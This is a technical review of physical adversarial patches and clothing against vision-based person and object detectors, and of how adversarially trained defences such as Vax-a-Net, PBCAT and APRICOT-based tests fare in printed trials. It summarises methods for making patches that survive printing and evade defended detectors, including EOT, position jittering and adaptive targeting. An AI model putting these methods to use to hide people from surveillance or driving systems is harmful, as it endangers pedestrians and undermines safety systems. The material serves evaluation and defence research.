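An expectation over transformation (EOT) program simulates only some of these steps. The usual ones are rotation, scaling, brightness, contrast and noise, according to *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025). *DOEPatch* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2023) simulates more because its patch is meant to be printed on a T-shirt. Its program bends the patch with thin-plate splines, then uses the size of each person's box to estimate their distance and blurs the patch more for distant people. It then rotates and shifts the patch, and finally changes the light and adds noise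 across the whole image.

| Step | Usual EOT program | DOEPatch |
|---|---|---|
| Printer's colour shift | No | No |
| Folds in cloth | No | Smooth bending |
| Light | Brightness and contrast | Brightness and contrast |
| Turning away from the camera | No | Approximated by rotation and shifting |
| Distance | Scaling | Scaling and blur |
| Sensor noise | Random noise | Random noise |
| Compression and camera software | No | No |

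Both kinds of program often add a non-printability score, which doesn't simulate the printer's colour shift. Some attackers also add shear or perspective changes, which come closer to a real change of viewpoint than rotation does.

### How distance shrinks a patch

The effect of distance is easy to calculate. If a camera has a focal length of $f$ pixels, a flat object of width $W$ at distance $Z$, facing the camera, has a width in the photograph of

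$$w = \frac{fW}{Z}$$

In a frame 1,920 pixels wide, taken by a camera with a focal length of 1,500 pixels, a 30 cm patch is $1{,}500 \times 0.3 / 3 = 150$ pixels wide at 3 metres and 50 pixels wide at 9 metres. Many detectors shrink the frame before they process it. A detector with an input 416 pixels wide scales each length by $416/1{,}920$, or about 0.22, so the patch becomes about 33 pixels wide at 3 metres and 11 at 9 metres.

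The last column of the table shows how much detail disappears if the original file is 300 by 300 pixels.

| Distance | Width in the frame | Width at the detector's input | File pixels per input pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 300 pixels | 65 pixels | about 21 |
| 3 m | 150 pixels | 33 pixels | about 85 |
| 9 m | 50 pixels | 11 pixels | about 770 |

At 9 metres, each input pixel covers almost 3 cm of paper. A chequerboard of 1 cm black and white squares would become plain grey in the detector's input, and an adversarial pattern would lose details of that size in the same way. A larger input keeps more of the pattern. At an input width of 640 pixels, which several of the attacks in this section use, the patch would be 50 pixels wide at 3 metres and 17 at 9 metres.

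A person and the patch they wear shrink together as they move away from the camera, so the patch covers the same share of the body. An EOT program that scales the patch to fit each person's box therefore simulates distance reasonably well, as long as the training photographs include distant people. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* that the photographs usually don't. Attackers tend to optimise patches on images about 600 pixels wide, whereas driving datasets have images 1,200 to 1,920 pixels wide in which pedestrians take up much less of the frame.

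Cao and colleagues padded half of their training images with a large border, so people took up less of each image. They also used a new loss that targets a box's position as well as its confidence. Averaged over seven sets of driving images, their digital attack made at least one person disappear completely in 47.71% of images, compared with 35.94% for an earlier attack. Both patches were made on YOLOv2. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the padding.

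In an extreme case of sensitivity to size, Hartnett and colleagues found that shrinking one digital adversarial patch to 89.5% of its original size stopped the attack entirely. Shrinking the background image by the same amount and leaving the patch alone had the same effect. The change of scale was far larger in their desert test. They had optimised one patch on satellite images in which each pixel covers 30 cm of ground, so the 160-pixel patch represented a square 48 metres wide, but the printed version was 4 feet (1.2 metres) wide.

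Bagley and colleagues tried to make patches that survive resizing. While optimising the patch, they grouped neighbouring pixels into clusters and gave each cluster a single colour, which produced coarser shapes with sharp borders. They compared their patches with the one by Thys and colleagues at distances of 2 to 9 metres and at angles of up to 45 degrees to either side. A screen displayed each patch in front of a life-sized cardboard cut-out of a celebrity to keep the pose, lighting and patch position the same.

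The clustered patches lowered the detector's score more than the older patch did at most distances and angles. All the patches tended to weaken as the camera moved away, though unevenly, with large jumps at some distances. The detector's score for cut-outs without an adversarial patch also fell with distance, so a missed person at 9 metres isn't necessarily evidence of a successful attack. The patches were shown on a screen instead of printed, so these tests include the effects of the camera and distance but not of ink and paper.

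### How much strength undefended attacks lose in print

Biton and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. They used two existing attacks, DPatch for YOLOv3 and Robust DPatch (from *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*) for Faster R-CNN. They tested each patch on a car, a stop sign, a bottle, a cup and a potted plant, first pasting it into a photograph, then printing it as a sticker and photographing the object from half a metre away. The table gives the detectors' mean confidence in the correct object.

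| Detector | No patch | Pasted patch | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Mean of both | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.90 |

The pasted patches lowered confidence by 0.31 on average and the printed ones by 0.07, so less than a quarter of the effect remained after printing. The attack was fairly weak even before printing. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the pasted patches would have hidden two of the ten objects (YOLOv3's cup and potted plant), and the printed patches would have hidden none. Biton and colleagues list no random transformations among their optimisation settings, so an attacker who included them might have lost less of the effect in print.

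The poster test by Wu, Lim and colleagues is larger and closer to the way someone would use a patch. They took 630 photographs of a person at 15 locations and two distances, either without a poster or holding one of ten posters at two heights. Their patches worked well in digital tests, where the best one for YOLOv2 cut its AP from 63.6 to 10.7, while a plain grey patch of the same size only reduced it to 48.0. The printed posters also lowered AP and hid some people, but they were less effective than the digitally pasted versions. Holding the best poster upside down greatly weakened it, so its effect depended on the pattern and not just on covering the body.

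They also took 360 photographs of people with and without printed shirts, at ten locations. Sweatshirts with the YOLOv2 pattern hid the wearer from YOLOv2 about half the time but didn't work well on other detectors.

To find out why attacks weaken, Wu, Lim and colleagues made "paper dolls". They printed photographs of people, laid small paper patches on top and photographed the result. The dolls are flat and have no fabric, but the patches did only slightly better on them than on posters. The researchers concluded that the camera causes most of the loss, through processing, pixelation and compression. This is plausible, but they had to assume that their printer reproduced the patches faithfully. Biton and colleagues measured colour changes that make this assumption less certain, and the dolls can't test it because every patch on them was printed.

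Hartnett and colleagues had the worst results with printed patches. They optimised patches against four versions of Faster R-CNN, three of which they had fine-tuned on aerial images. The patches were meant to produce false detections and hide nearby objects. On one version, a digitally pasted patch cut mAP from 0.71 to 0.14, while a patch of random pixels had no effect. They then attached printed patches to a Jeep's roof or laid them along its route, and filmed from a drone, mostly at 400 feet (about 120 metres). In 22 videos, they found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

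The geometry explains much of this. At that height, a camera with a focal length of 1,500 pixels would record a 4-foot patch as a square 15 pixels wide. Hartnett and colleagues also used EOT for only one patch, and its random resizing didn't help. When they photographed the printed patches up close with a phone, the detector reported many false objects, so the patches weren't simply misprinted. Pasting a patch into the desert images also worked, so the scenery wasn't the problem either.

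Hartnett and colleagues found evidence that patches optimised for one scale fail at a very different one. This is narrower than their conclusion that patches aren't currently a serious threat to detectors that work on overhead images. Their detectors were also weak to begin with. The version that produced the published drone frames had an mAP of only 0.05 on its own test set, and it labelled the Jeep a haul truck.

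### Recent attacks that report success in print

Two attacks from 2026 give attackers more reason for optimism about printed patches. Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, make a patch that simultaneously lowers the confidence of a person detector's boxes, moves the boxes away from the person, and interferes with the step that removes duplicate boxes. During optimisation they vary brightness, rotation, scale and perspective, and add noise.

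They printed the patch at 24 by 24 cm and had people wear it at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres from the camera, facing it directly or turned 30 degrees to either side. They ran 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle, 180 in total. They describe the success rates as high, with the strongest results at 1 to 1.5 metres and somewhat weaker ones at an angle.

These distances are very short for a surveillance camera. With the focal length from the earlier calculation, a 24 cm patch at 1.5 metres would be 240 pixels wide in the frame and 80 pixels wide after the frame is resized to an input width of 640. At 9 metres, it would be 13 pixels wide after resizing. At half a metre, a 1,920 by 1,080 frame would cover only 64 by 36 cm, so it would show little of the person except the chest and the patch. The test therefore covers the range where a printed patch keeps most of its detail.

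Twenty trials give only a rough estimate of a patch's success rate in any single setting. If a patch succeeds in 18 of 20 trials, a 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 70% to 97%. The trials would also need to use different poses or places, because repeated photographs of the same scene add little information.

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, optimise one patch against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together so that it also works on other detectors. They slightly vary the patch's size, angle and colour, and sometimes blank out part of it so that the attack doesn't depend on one area. In digital tests on COCO photographs, the patch reduced mAP to an average of 28.32 across three detectors, compared with 54.24 for a plain grey patch.

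They printed the patch and photographed it on vehicles and people, outdoors and indoors. They report high success rates in the physical world, but their evidence is a set of example pictures. They give no distances, angles, number of trials or figure for the success rate. The pictures show that the printed patch can work, but not how often.

Success rates also depend on how a study counts partial detections. Cao and colleagues note that a patch can break one correct box into several small ones, or shrink it until it covers only the upper body. AP and the usual ASR count either case as a missed person, even though a car that detected half a pedestrian would still brake. Wu, Lim and colleagues similarly found that their shirts lowered AP more than they lowered the share of people detected. In their photographs, they counted a box that covered less than half the person as a "partial success"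 and reported it separately. Yan and colleagues don't say how they treated such boxes, so some of their reported successes may be partial.

The tests differ in distance, patch size and how the attackers prepared the pattern, so the high and low results don't really contradict each other. Attackers who simulated changes in viewpoint and light (EOT) and stayed within 1.5 metres report high success. The attack that failed completely used almost no EOT and a camera 120 metres away. Nobody has run the Yan and Hartnett patches under the same conditions, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the method and how much from the distance.

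### Why a weak printed attack says little about a defence

In the sticker test by Biton and colleagues, undefended detectors had a mean confidence of 0.90 with the printed patch and 0.97 without it, so a defence could gain at most 0.07 by undoing the patch's effect. If a detector trained on patches reached 0.95 in the same test, that would not by itself show strong robustness, because it is only 0.05 above the undefended result.

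A gain that small is hard to tell apart from chance. YOLOv3's confidence in the potted plant rose from 0.81 without a patch to 0.87 with the printed one, the opposite of what an attacker would want. In the desert test, there would be nothing to gain, because an undefended detector already ignored every patch.

A weak printed attack also doesn't show that the scene is safe from a stronger one. Biton and colleagues demonstrated this by optimising a patch in the physical world. They project the patch onto the object, photograph it, adjust the pattern to lower the detector's confidence, and repeat. The optimiser works with the colours and noise the camera records, so it doesn't have to simulate them.

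They compared the projected patch with printed stickers on four objects, again using DPatch on YOLOv3. The printed patch barely affected the detector's scores for the stop sign (1.00) and the car (0.96), and the potted plant still scored 0.86 and the cup 0.65. With the projected patch, the scores fell to 0 for the stop sign, 0.16 for the car, 0.26 for the potted plant and 0.15 for the cup. A defence that passed a test with the printed patch might still have failed against the projected one.

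The comparison isn't entirely fair to the stickers, because the projector lights up the surroundings as well as the patch. The result also depends on the surface and the viewpoint. The projected attack completely hid white, light grey and yellow cups but lowered confidence in a blue one by only 45%. When Biton and colleagues used a camera with two lenses and took the higher of the two scores, the car's confidence score was 0.59 instead of 0.16. Still, the result shows that much of the stickers' weakness came from how the attacker made the pattern.

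Losses measured on undefended detectors also cannot be used to correct a defended detector's digital score, because an attacker who targets the defended detector will end up with a different pattern. The finding that less than a quarter of the digital effect survived printing may therefore not hold for a patch-trained detector. If the training has removed the detector's sensitivity to fine detail, the new pattern may consist of larger shapes, which survive blur and resizing better. It could also rely on subtle colour differences that a printer destroys. The only way to find out is to print and photograph patterns made for the defended detector.

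## Which adversarially trained models have met printed patterns, and how did they fare?

Few teams have tested adversarially trained models against printed patterns. Published results exist for at least two patch-trained models. Gittings and colleagues tested the Vax-a-Net classifier on 126 photographs, and Li and colleagues tested the PBCAT detector on four videos. Both teams describe the printed test in a single paragraph near the end of a paper about digital results, where it is easy to overlook.

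A few related tests help in interpreting these two. In *Adversarial Pixel Masking*, Chiang, Chan and Wu (2021) used a printed patch on real streets to test a detector trained jointly with a network that blacks out patches. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested nine defended detectors, one of them l-infinity-trained, on footage of people wearing printed adversarial clothes. APRICOT, a public set of photographs by Braunegg and colleagues, lets researchers test a detector on printed patches without printing any themselves.

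### Vax-a-Net: one patch in 126 photographs

Gittings and colleagues tested whether their defence still worked when a patch looked different from its digital form. They used Brown and colleagues' method to make a patch intended to make the VGG19 classifier output "potpie". They placed the printed patch on or around objects from 47 ImageNet categories, took 126 photographs with a Google Pixel 2 phone, and ran the undefended and defended classifiers on them.

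The supplement to the paper shows 50 of these photographs and labels each with its object's ImageNet number. They cover 26 categories, mostly household or office objects such as a computer keyboard, a microwave, a frying pan and a purse. Gittings and colleagues don't list the size of the printed patch, the distances, the angles or the lighting.

The undefended classifier labeled 84 photographs "potpie" and 9 correctly, for a reported attack success rate (ASR) of 90.3%. The defended classifier labeled 5 "potpie" and 71 correctly, for a reported ASR of 6.6%. Both percentages leave out photographs that received any other label, since 84 is 90.3% of 93 and 5 is 6.6% of 76. A classifier that gave some third label to 125 photographs and the correct label to one would therefore have an ASR of 0%. The table below uses all 126 photographs.

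| Label | Undefended VGG19 | Defended VGG19 |
|---|---|---|
| "Potpie" (the attacker's aim) | 84 (67%) | 5 (4%) |
| Correct object | 9 (7%) | 71 (56%) |
| Any other label | 33 (26%) | 50 (40%) |

The defence still looks good when all the photographs are counted. Accuracy rose from 7% to 56%, and the classifier almost stopped giving the attacker's label. But it still got 44% of the photographs wrong, nearly always by giving some other label.

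Even without a patch, a classifier could reasonably label a photograph of a keyboard "desk" or "monitor". If VGG19 were as accurate on these scenes as on clean ImageNet images (about 69%), it would get about 87 of the 126 right without the patch, so 71 would be most of the number we could expect. This is only a guess, because Gittings and colleagues report no photographs of the same objects without the patch.

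The test also used only one patch, so although it covered many scenes, it gives little indication of how much results would vary between patches. The choice of target may have helped the defence too. The generator made patches for "potpie" during training, so the classifier had already trained on patches designed to produce that answer. A patch aimed at a category outside the training list would have been a harder test.

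Whether the attack was adaptive matters a good deal, but Gittings and colleagues write only that they made the patch to attack "a VGG network". This was most likely the original, undefended classifier, which the printed patch fooled in two-thirds of the photographs. Patches that their generator made for the defended classifier tended to stop working on the original as training went on.

If the printed patches were made using the undefended classifier, the printed test used the easier of the two attacks. In the digital tests, with patches covering 10% of the image, the defended VGG19 classified 64.2% of images correctly when the patches were made using the undefended classifier and 41.0% when they were made using the defended one. The 56% in print would then apply only to patches made using the undefended classifier.

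### PBCAT: four videos of borrowed clothes

The four PBCAT videos show people in AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothes, both indoors and outdoors.

*Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022) describes how the AdvTexture team trained a network to generate a pattern that can extend to any size, printed it on a large cloth, and made T-shirts, skirts and dresses from it. Because the pattern repeats, part of it faces the camera whichever way the wearer turns. *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (2023) describes how the AdvCaT team optimised its pattern on a 3D model of a clothed person and restricted it to shapes and colours that look like ordinary camouflage.

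Li and colleagues report that an undefended Faster R-CNN often missed the wearer in these videos, while the PBCAT-trained version detected the wearer in most frames. They provide a demonstration video but no counts.

In a one-minute video at 30 frames per second, a detector could miss the wearer in 800 of the 1,800 frames and still find the person in "most frames." That might be enough for a surveillance system that raises an alarm after one detection, but it would be worrying in a car. Li and colleagues don't say whether the misses were scattered or clustered, for example whenever the wearer stood far away or turned sideways.

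The attack was not adaptive, because both sets of clothes are older than PBCAT and could not have been optimised on it. Li and colleagues don't say which detector the clothes in the videos were made for, which matters because both attacks transfer imperfectly. The AdvTexture team describes the transfer of its patterns between detectors as "not very good", and the AdvCaT team reports poor success rates on some detectors that its patterns weren't optimised on.

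The undefended Faster R-CNN often missed the wearers, though, so PBCAT's better result isn't just a failure of the clothes to transfer.

We can't tell from the videos which part of PBCAT's training made the difference. When they describe the videos, Li and colleagues compare only the undefended and PBCAT detectors. L-infinity training alone, which also helped against digital versions of the clothes, might have produced much of the improvement.

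Their digital results also suggest that old patterns are an easy test for PBCAT. They used two published attacks to optimise patches against the undefended Faster R-CNN, then pasted the patches onto the Inria pedestrian photographs. Against T-SEA, AP50 was 31.7 for the undefended detector and 90.9 for PBCAT. Against the other attack, which makes natural-looking patches, it was 54.4 and 86.3. Both PBCAT scores are higher than the 77.6 it reached against an adaptive patch, although the attacks differ, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.

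The clothing tests are not independent, because Xiaolin Hu of Tsinghua University co-wrote both clothing papers, the PBCAT paper, and the study by Zhang and colleagues. The experimenters therefore know the clothes first-hand, but no outside group has yet repeated the PBCAT result.

### A masking network on the street

Adversarial Pixel Masking protects a detector by changing the image before the detector processes it. A small network called MaskNet looks at the image and gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1. The program multiplies each pixel by its number, so a zero turns the pixel black. MaskNet trains against patches in much the same way as a patch-trained detector:

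$$\min_{\xi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{p \in T} L\big(f(x' \odot g(x';\,\xi);\,\theta),\; y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x'$ is the image $x$ with the patch $p$ pasted in, $g$ is MaskNet with parameters $\xi$, and $f$ is the detector with parameters $\theta$. $T$ is the set of patches the attacker may use, and $L$ is the detector's loss for the correct boxes and labels $y$. The attacker knows both networks when making the patch. The outer minimisation changes only $\xi$, so the detector stays fixed and MaskNet has to learn to black out the patch.

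In the printed test, however, Chiang and colleagues also let the detector's parameters change during adversarial training. They did this to reduce overfitting, because the detector was the version of YOLOv3 they had trained on the Inria photographs, and Inria has only 614 training images. The system they tested outdoors therefore combined a masking network with a detector that was itself trained against patches.

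They made one patch meant to work in any scene, allowing for noise, rotation and changes in brightness after printing. They first checked that the printed patch hid a pedestrian who carried it from the ordinary YOLOv3. On the defended system, the defence worked well against the same patch in most of the cases they tested.

This evidence is like PBCAT's but even less detailed. Chiang and colleagues don't report the number of cases, the distances or the detection rate, and their pictures show a few street scenes. Since the printed patch also fooled the ordinary YOLOv3, they probably optimised it on that detector, though they don't say so.

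Chiang and colleagues also trained a YOLOv3 on patches without MaskNet, which is ordinary patch adversarial training, but they report only digital results for it. On Inria photographs, its mAP was 95.4 with a patch of random noise on each person and 88.9 with no patch. They suspect that the detector had learned to treat a patch as a sign of a person, because every person in the adversarial training images wore one. If so, a test in which every printed patch is on a person would make this detector look more robust than it is. Printed patches on walls or empty pavements would show whether it reports people who aren't there.

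The same detector, which Chiang and colleagues trained against 30-step attacks, was also fragile against longer ones. Its mAP was 77.8 under a 30-step attack and 48.6 under a 100-step one. The masked version scored 89.4 and 88.3 under the same two attacks.

### APRICOT: a shared set of photographed patches

APRICOT has 60 patches, one round and one square for each pairing of ten object categories with three detectors (Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet). Braunegg and colleagues printed them 10 inches (about 25 cm) wide on stiff matte paper, and each volunteer took three of them to at least five public places. Each patch appears in 10 to 42 of the 1,011 photographs. Annotators judged that about 60% of the photographs show the patch at an angle of 5 to 45 degrees, and in about a quarter the paper isn't flat.

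Braunegg and colleagues counted an attack as successful when a detector reported a non-existent object at the patch's position with confidence above 0.3. The table shows how often each undefended detector did this with the patches made for it, first pasted and then photographed.

| Detector | Intended object, pasted | Intended object, photographed | Any object, pasted | Any object, photographed |
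|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

The patches were much weaker in the photographs, partly because they were smaller. The pasted patches covered 5 to 25% of the image, while the photographed ones usually covered about 2%. Among patches that covered less than 10% of the image, the Faster R-CNN patches produced the intended object in 7% of the pasted images and 15% of the photographs. For the other two detectors, the figure was 5% or less in both tests. These results therefore don't show that printing alone caused the full drop in the table.

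The "any object" columns may partly measure how odd the cards look. In the photographs, detectors often labelled round patches as kites or umbrellas and square ones as televisions, handbags or books. Every photograph in the set contains an adversarial patch, so the set has no harmless patterned card for comparison.

Braunegg and colleagues tested several defences on the photographs, but none of them is adversarial training in the min-max sense. The closest is a Faster R-CNN they trained to detect patches as objects, using COCO images with patches pasted in. Its AP50 for finding the patches in the 873 test photographs was 94.3%. A version trained on patches of random noise scored 93.6%, so the detector had evidently learned to spot brightly patterned cards in general and didn't need examples of real attacks. These scores measure how well the detector finds patches, not whether it can ignore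 them and correctly detect everything else in the scene.

Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Segment and Complete*, also used APRICOT. Their defence, SAC, trains a network to mark the pixels that belong to a patch, expands the marked area to a full square, and removes it before the image reaches the detector. For the physical test, they drew masks by hand over the patches in the APRICOT photographs and used them to train the network. SAC reduced the attack success rate from 7.97% to 2.17%. The undefended detector already resisted about 92% of the attacks, so any defence had little room to improve on it.

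Liu and colleagues also adversarially trained a Faster R-CNN to compare with SAC in digital tests on COCO photographs and satellite images. Training on COCO took about 13 days on ten graphics processors, with ten passes through the training images at about 32 hours each. The APRICOT figures above are for SAC, not this detector.

Testing a patch-trained detector on APRICOT would take almost no effort by comparison, because the photographs are public. But a good score would be weak evidence of robustness. Braunegg and colleagues made all 60 patches for undefended detectors in 2019, and even those detectors falsely detected the intended object in at most 17% of the photographs.

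### Methods with only digital tests

The three best-known methods of patch adversarial training (DOA, Rao and colleagues' location search, and Metzen and colleagues' meta adversarial training) have been tested only digitally.

Zhang and colleagues also classify the methods of Rao and Metzen as tested only digitally. Their classification isn't fully reliable, because it says the same of SAC, which Liu and colleagues tested on APRICOT. But for Rao's and Metzen's methods, it agrees with the results the two teams published.

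Zhang and colleagues list one physically tested defence that comes close to adversarial training. The Universal Defensive Frame is a border of pixels around the image, trained in alternation with an attacking patch. A physical test of the frame is weak evidence about patch-trained detectors, because the frame is used with an ordinary detector. The frame did badly in Li and colleagues' digital tests, where a detector attacked with Thys and colleagues' patch had an AP50 of 19.3 with the frame and 37.3 without it.

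Segmentation models, which label every pixel so that a self-driving car can tell road from pavement, offer a comparison from outside classification and detection. In *SEGGUARD*, Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse adapted the Vax-a-Net generator to train three of these models on street scenes. They measured accuracy by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is 1 when the predicted areas match the true ones exactly. With an untargeted patch optimised on each model, the undefended DDRNet's mIoU fell from 0.78 to 0.53, while the best defended version's fell from 0.76 to 0.74.

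That loss is smaller than any detector's or classifier's in the printed tests, but SegGuard's results are all digital. Its training also varied the patch's size by only 20% either way and never rotated it. A patch on a real street would change far more than that as a car drove towards it.

### The printed tests side by side

The table lists tests of printed patterns on models that had some form of training against attacks. For comparison, the last two rows cover defences that detect or remove patches.

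| Model | Training | Printed object | Adaptive? | Images | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vax-a-Net (VGG19 classifier) | Patches from a generator | One "potpie" patch on or around objects of 47 categories | Probably not | 126 photographs | 56% correct, against 7% undefended |
| PBCAT (Faster R-CNN) | Patches and whole-image noise | AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothes | No | Four videos | Wearer found in most frames; the undefended detector often missed the wearer |
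| Adversarial Pixel Masking (YOLOv3) | Masking network and detector, both against patches | One patch carried by pedestrians | Probably not | No count given | Worked in most cases |
| Faster R-CNN tested by Zhang and colleagues | l-infinity, no patches | Shirt and trousers | Yes, on a group of defended detectors | Video frames of two people | ASR above 64%, against 96% undefended |
| Faster R-CNN by Braunegg and colleagues | Pasted patches as an extra class | 54 APRICOT patches | No | 873 photographs | AP50 of 94.3% for finding the patch |
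| SAC (Faster R-CNN) | Separate network that finds and removes patches | APRICOT patches | No | APRICOT photographs | ASR of 2.17%, against 7.97% undefended |

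## Can a printed pattern made for the defended model defeat it?

Most of the printed tests described so far used patterns made for an undefended model. The exception is Zhang and colleagues' test of the l-infinity-trained Faster R-CNN, for which they optimised a pattern against the defended detector itself and had it made into clothes. Digital tests had already suggested that this change of target makes a large difference.

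### One attack aimed at two versions of a detector

In 2021, Gittings and colleagues trained detectors against a patch generator and attacked each detector twice, first with patches optimised on the original network, whose weights are public, and then with patches optimised the same way on the defended network. The table gives mAP on COCO photographs for each detector and backbone. The Mask R-CNN figures are for boxes.

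| Detector | Undefended, patches made for it | Defended, patches made for the undefended version | Defended, patches made for it | Defended, random-noise patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 3.86 | 33.06 | 5.63 | 36.39 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNeXt-101 | 4.49 | 36.63 | 7.34 | 38.86 |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 3.52 | 30.94 | 4.43 | 33.93 |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 4.00 | 28.27 | 7.91 | 37.14 |
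| Mask R-CNN, ResNeXt-101 | 4.36 | 40.55 | 14.89 | 40.38 |

Against the new patches, the defended Faster R-CNN with the ResNet-50 backbone scored 5.63, hardly better than the undefended version's 3.86. The share of the attack's strength that the attacker recovers by switching targets can be written as

$$R = \frac{N - A}{N - U}$$

where $N$ is the defended model's score against patterns made for the undefended one, $A$ is its score against patterns made for it, and $U$ is the undefended model's score against patterns made for that model. $R$ is 0% if the new pattern does no more damage than the old one, and 100% if the defended model ends up as badly off as the undefended model. Here it is $(33.06 - 5.63)/(33.06 - 3.86)$, or 94%. The Mask R-CNN with the larger backbone did best, with an $R$ of 71%.

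Gittings and colleagues think the generator probably didn't produce enough different attacks during training, perhaps because they trained for too short a time or chose the wrong optimiser or schedule. Another possible reason is that the generator's patches had only 64 by 64 pixels, while the test patches had 300 by 300, so the detectors never trained on the finer detail that the larger size allows. If the test patches rely on that detail, they might lose much of their effect in print, but nobody has printed them to check.

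The Vax-a-Net classifiers held up better in the same kind of digital test. For VGG19 and patches covering 10% of the image, $R$ was 39%, based on the accuracies given earlier. When the patch covered 25%, Gittings and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 49.5% against old patches to 14.7% against new ones, and $R$ was 71%. At that size, the new patches also produced the attacker's chosen label in 38.5% of images, versus 3.1% for the old ones. A mismatch in size can't explain the weakness, because 25% was within the range used in training.

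Testing a model against both old and new patches also guards against overestimating its robustness. Some defences only make a model's gradients uninformative, so an optimiser working on the defended model gets stuck, and the new patches do less damage than the old ones. Gittings and colleagues found lower accuracy against the new patches on all three classifiers they tested, so the training doesn't seem to have worked by hiding gradients.

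Patches made for the defended model also work better against PBCAT-trained detectors than patches made for other models, though the difference is smaller. Li and colleagues attacked the PBCAT-trained Faster R-CNN with patches optimised on two other PBCAT-trained detectors, and its AP50 was 80.7 and 83.1. Its AP50 was 77.6 against a patch made for it.

### From a larger patch to a full outfit

Zhang and colleagues observed that researchers usually test defences against patches of one standard size. They chose a defence called Feature Norm Clipping (FNC), which limits the size of a detector's internal feature values because adversarial patches tend to make them unusually large. The standard patch is a square with sides one-fifth as long as the diagonal of the person's bounding box. If the box measures 100 by 240 pixels, the patch is 52 pixels wide and covers about 11% of it.

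With a patch of this size, Faster R-CNN with FNC had an AP above 53 even under adaptive attack, compared with 37.30 for the undefended detector. Patches up to 50% wider were also tested. The widest was 78 pixels in this example, about a quarter of the box. Even at these sizes, patches made for the undefended detector left the defended one with an AP above 60. But the largest patch made for the defended detector lowered its AP to about that of the undefended detector.

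Someone carrying a board that big would look strange, so Zhang and colleagues turned to clothes, which can cover most of the body without attracting as much attention. They used the rendering program from the earlier AdvCaT study but dropped its requirement that the pattern look like camouflage, so the optimiser could set every pixel of the texture freely. In outline, it looks for

$$\hat p_m = \arg\min_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{b,\,t}\big[\, s_m(R_{3D}(p, b, t)) \,\big] + \lambda\, TV(p)$$

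where $R_{3D}$ renders a three-dimensional figure wearing texture $p$ in front of background $b$, under a random choice $t$ of viewing angle and other transformations. The term $s_m$ stands for how strongly detector $m$ responds to the person, $TV$ is the total variation from the earlier formula, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The program also bends the texture with thin-plate splines to imitate cloth. It optimised each texture in 100 passes through the same background scenes that Li and colleagues used.

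This is EOT applied to a whole outfit. To make a non-adaptive attack adaptive, the attacker only has to replace the undefended detector in $s_m$ with the defended one.

Zhang and colleagues also added position jittering, because a tailor can't place every part of a pattern exactly where the computer model has it and people's bodies differ in shape. The program optimises a texture 10% wider and taller than the one it needs and renders a random crop of it at each step. If the final texture is 1,000 pixels wide, the program works on one 1,100 pixels wide and starts each crop between 0 and 100 pixels from the left edge. They print the centre crop, so the optimisation has already included shifts of up to 50 pixels in either direction.

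In digital tests, shifting the texture raised the detector's AP, but less so for textures optimised with more jittering. Zhang and colleagues didn't print a version optimised without jittering, so it isn't clear how much jittering helped the real clothes.

### Four outfits and two wearers

Zhang and colleagues optimised a separate texture for each of three versions of Faster R-CNN: the undefended detector, the l-infinity-trained one and the one with FNC. They optimised a fourth texture on all three together. They printed each texture on cloth and had the cloth made into a shirt and trousers.

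The l-infinity-trained detector came from earlier work at the same university. Li and colleagues also used its training method, which let every pixel change by up to 4/255, as the strongest baseline for PBCAT. The detector's weights are available online, so an attacker could make patterns for a system that uses them without breaking into anything.

Two actors, 178 and 188 cm tall, wore the clothes, so the test provides little evidence about how well the pattern works on shorter people. Each actor turned in a circle four metres from the camera, and the researchers took evenly spaced frames from the video and drew the correct boxes by hand. They counted an attack as successful if the detector reported no person box with confidence above 0.5 that overlapped the true box by more than half. By this rule, a confident box around only the wearer's head and shoulders counts as a successful attack.

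The table gives the results for the trained and undefended detectors, with the digital AP50 beside the printed ASR.

| Clothes made for | Trained detector, digital AP50 | Trained detector, printed ASR | Undefended detector, digital AP50 | Undefended detector, printed ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended detector | 62.65 | 5.47% | 0.03 | 96.09% |
| l-infinity-trained detector | 5.97 | 76.56% | 4.40 | 67.97% |
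| Detector with FNC | 69.12 | 7.81% | 1.94 | 78.12% |
| All three together | 11.08 | 64.84% | 0.19 | 96.09% |

Zhang and colleagues found that clothes made for the undefended detector hid the wearer from that detector in 96.09% of frames but from the trained detector in only 5.47%. Clothes made for the trained detector hid the wearer from it in 76.56% of frames, so testing only the first clothes would have made the defence look much stronger than it was. These percentages are all multiples of 1/128, which fits 128 frames per outfit. The trained detector therefore probably missed the wearer in 7 frames with the first clothes and 98 with the second.

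The printed test includes no ordinary clothes, but the first row partly makes up for this. The trained detector found the wearers in about 95% of frames when they wore a garish outfit made for another model, so the room, camera and actors, which were the same, can't explain the failure rate of 76.56%. The test has no similar check for the undefended detector, which missed the wearers in at least two-thirds of the frames whatever they wore. In the digital test, though, the undefended detector had an AP of 88.52 when the rendered figure wore a random texture, so unusual clothes alone don't seem to defeat it.

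The training still helps when each detector faces the outfit that works best against it. The ASR is 96.09% for the undefended detector and 76.56% for the trained one, a drop of about 20 percentage points. That is modest for a detector that seemed almost immune to the first outfit.

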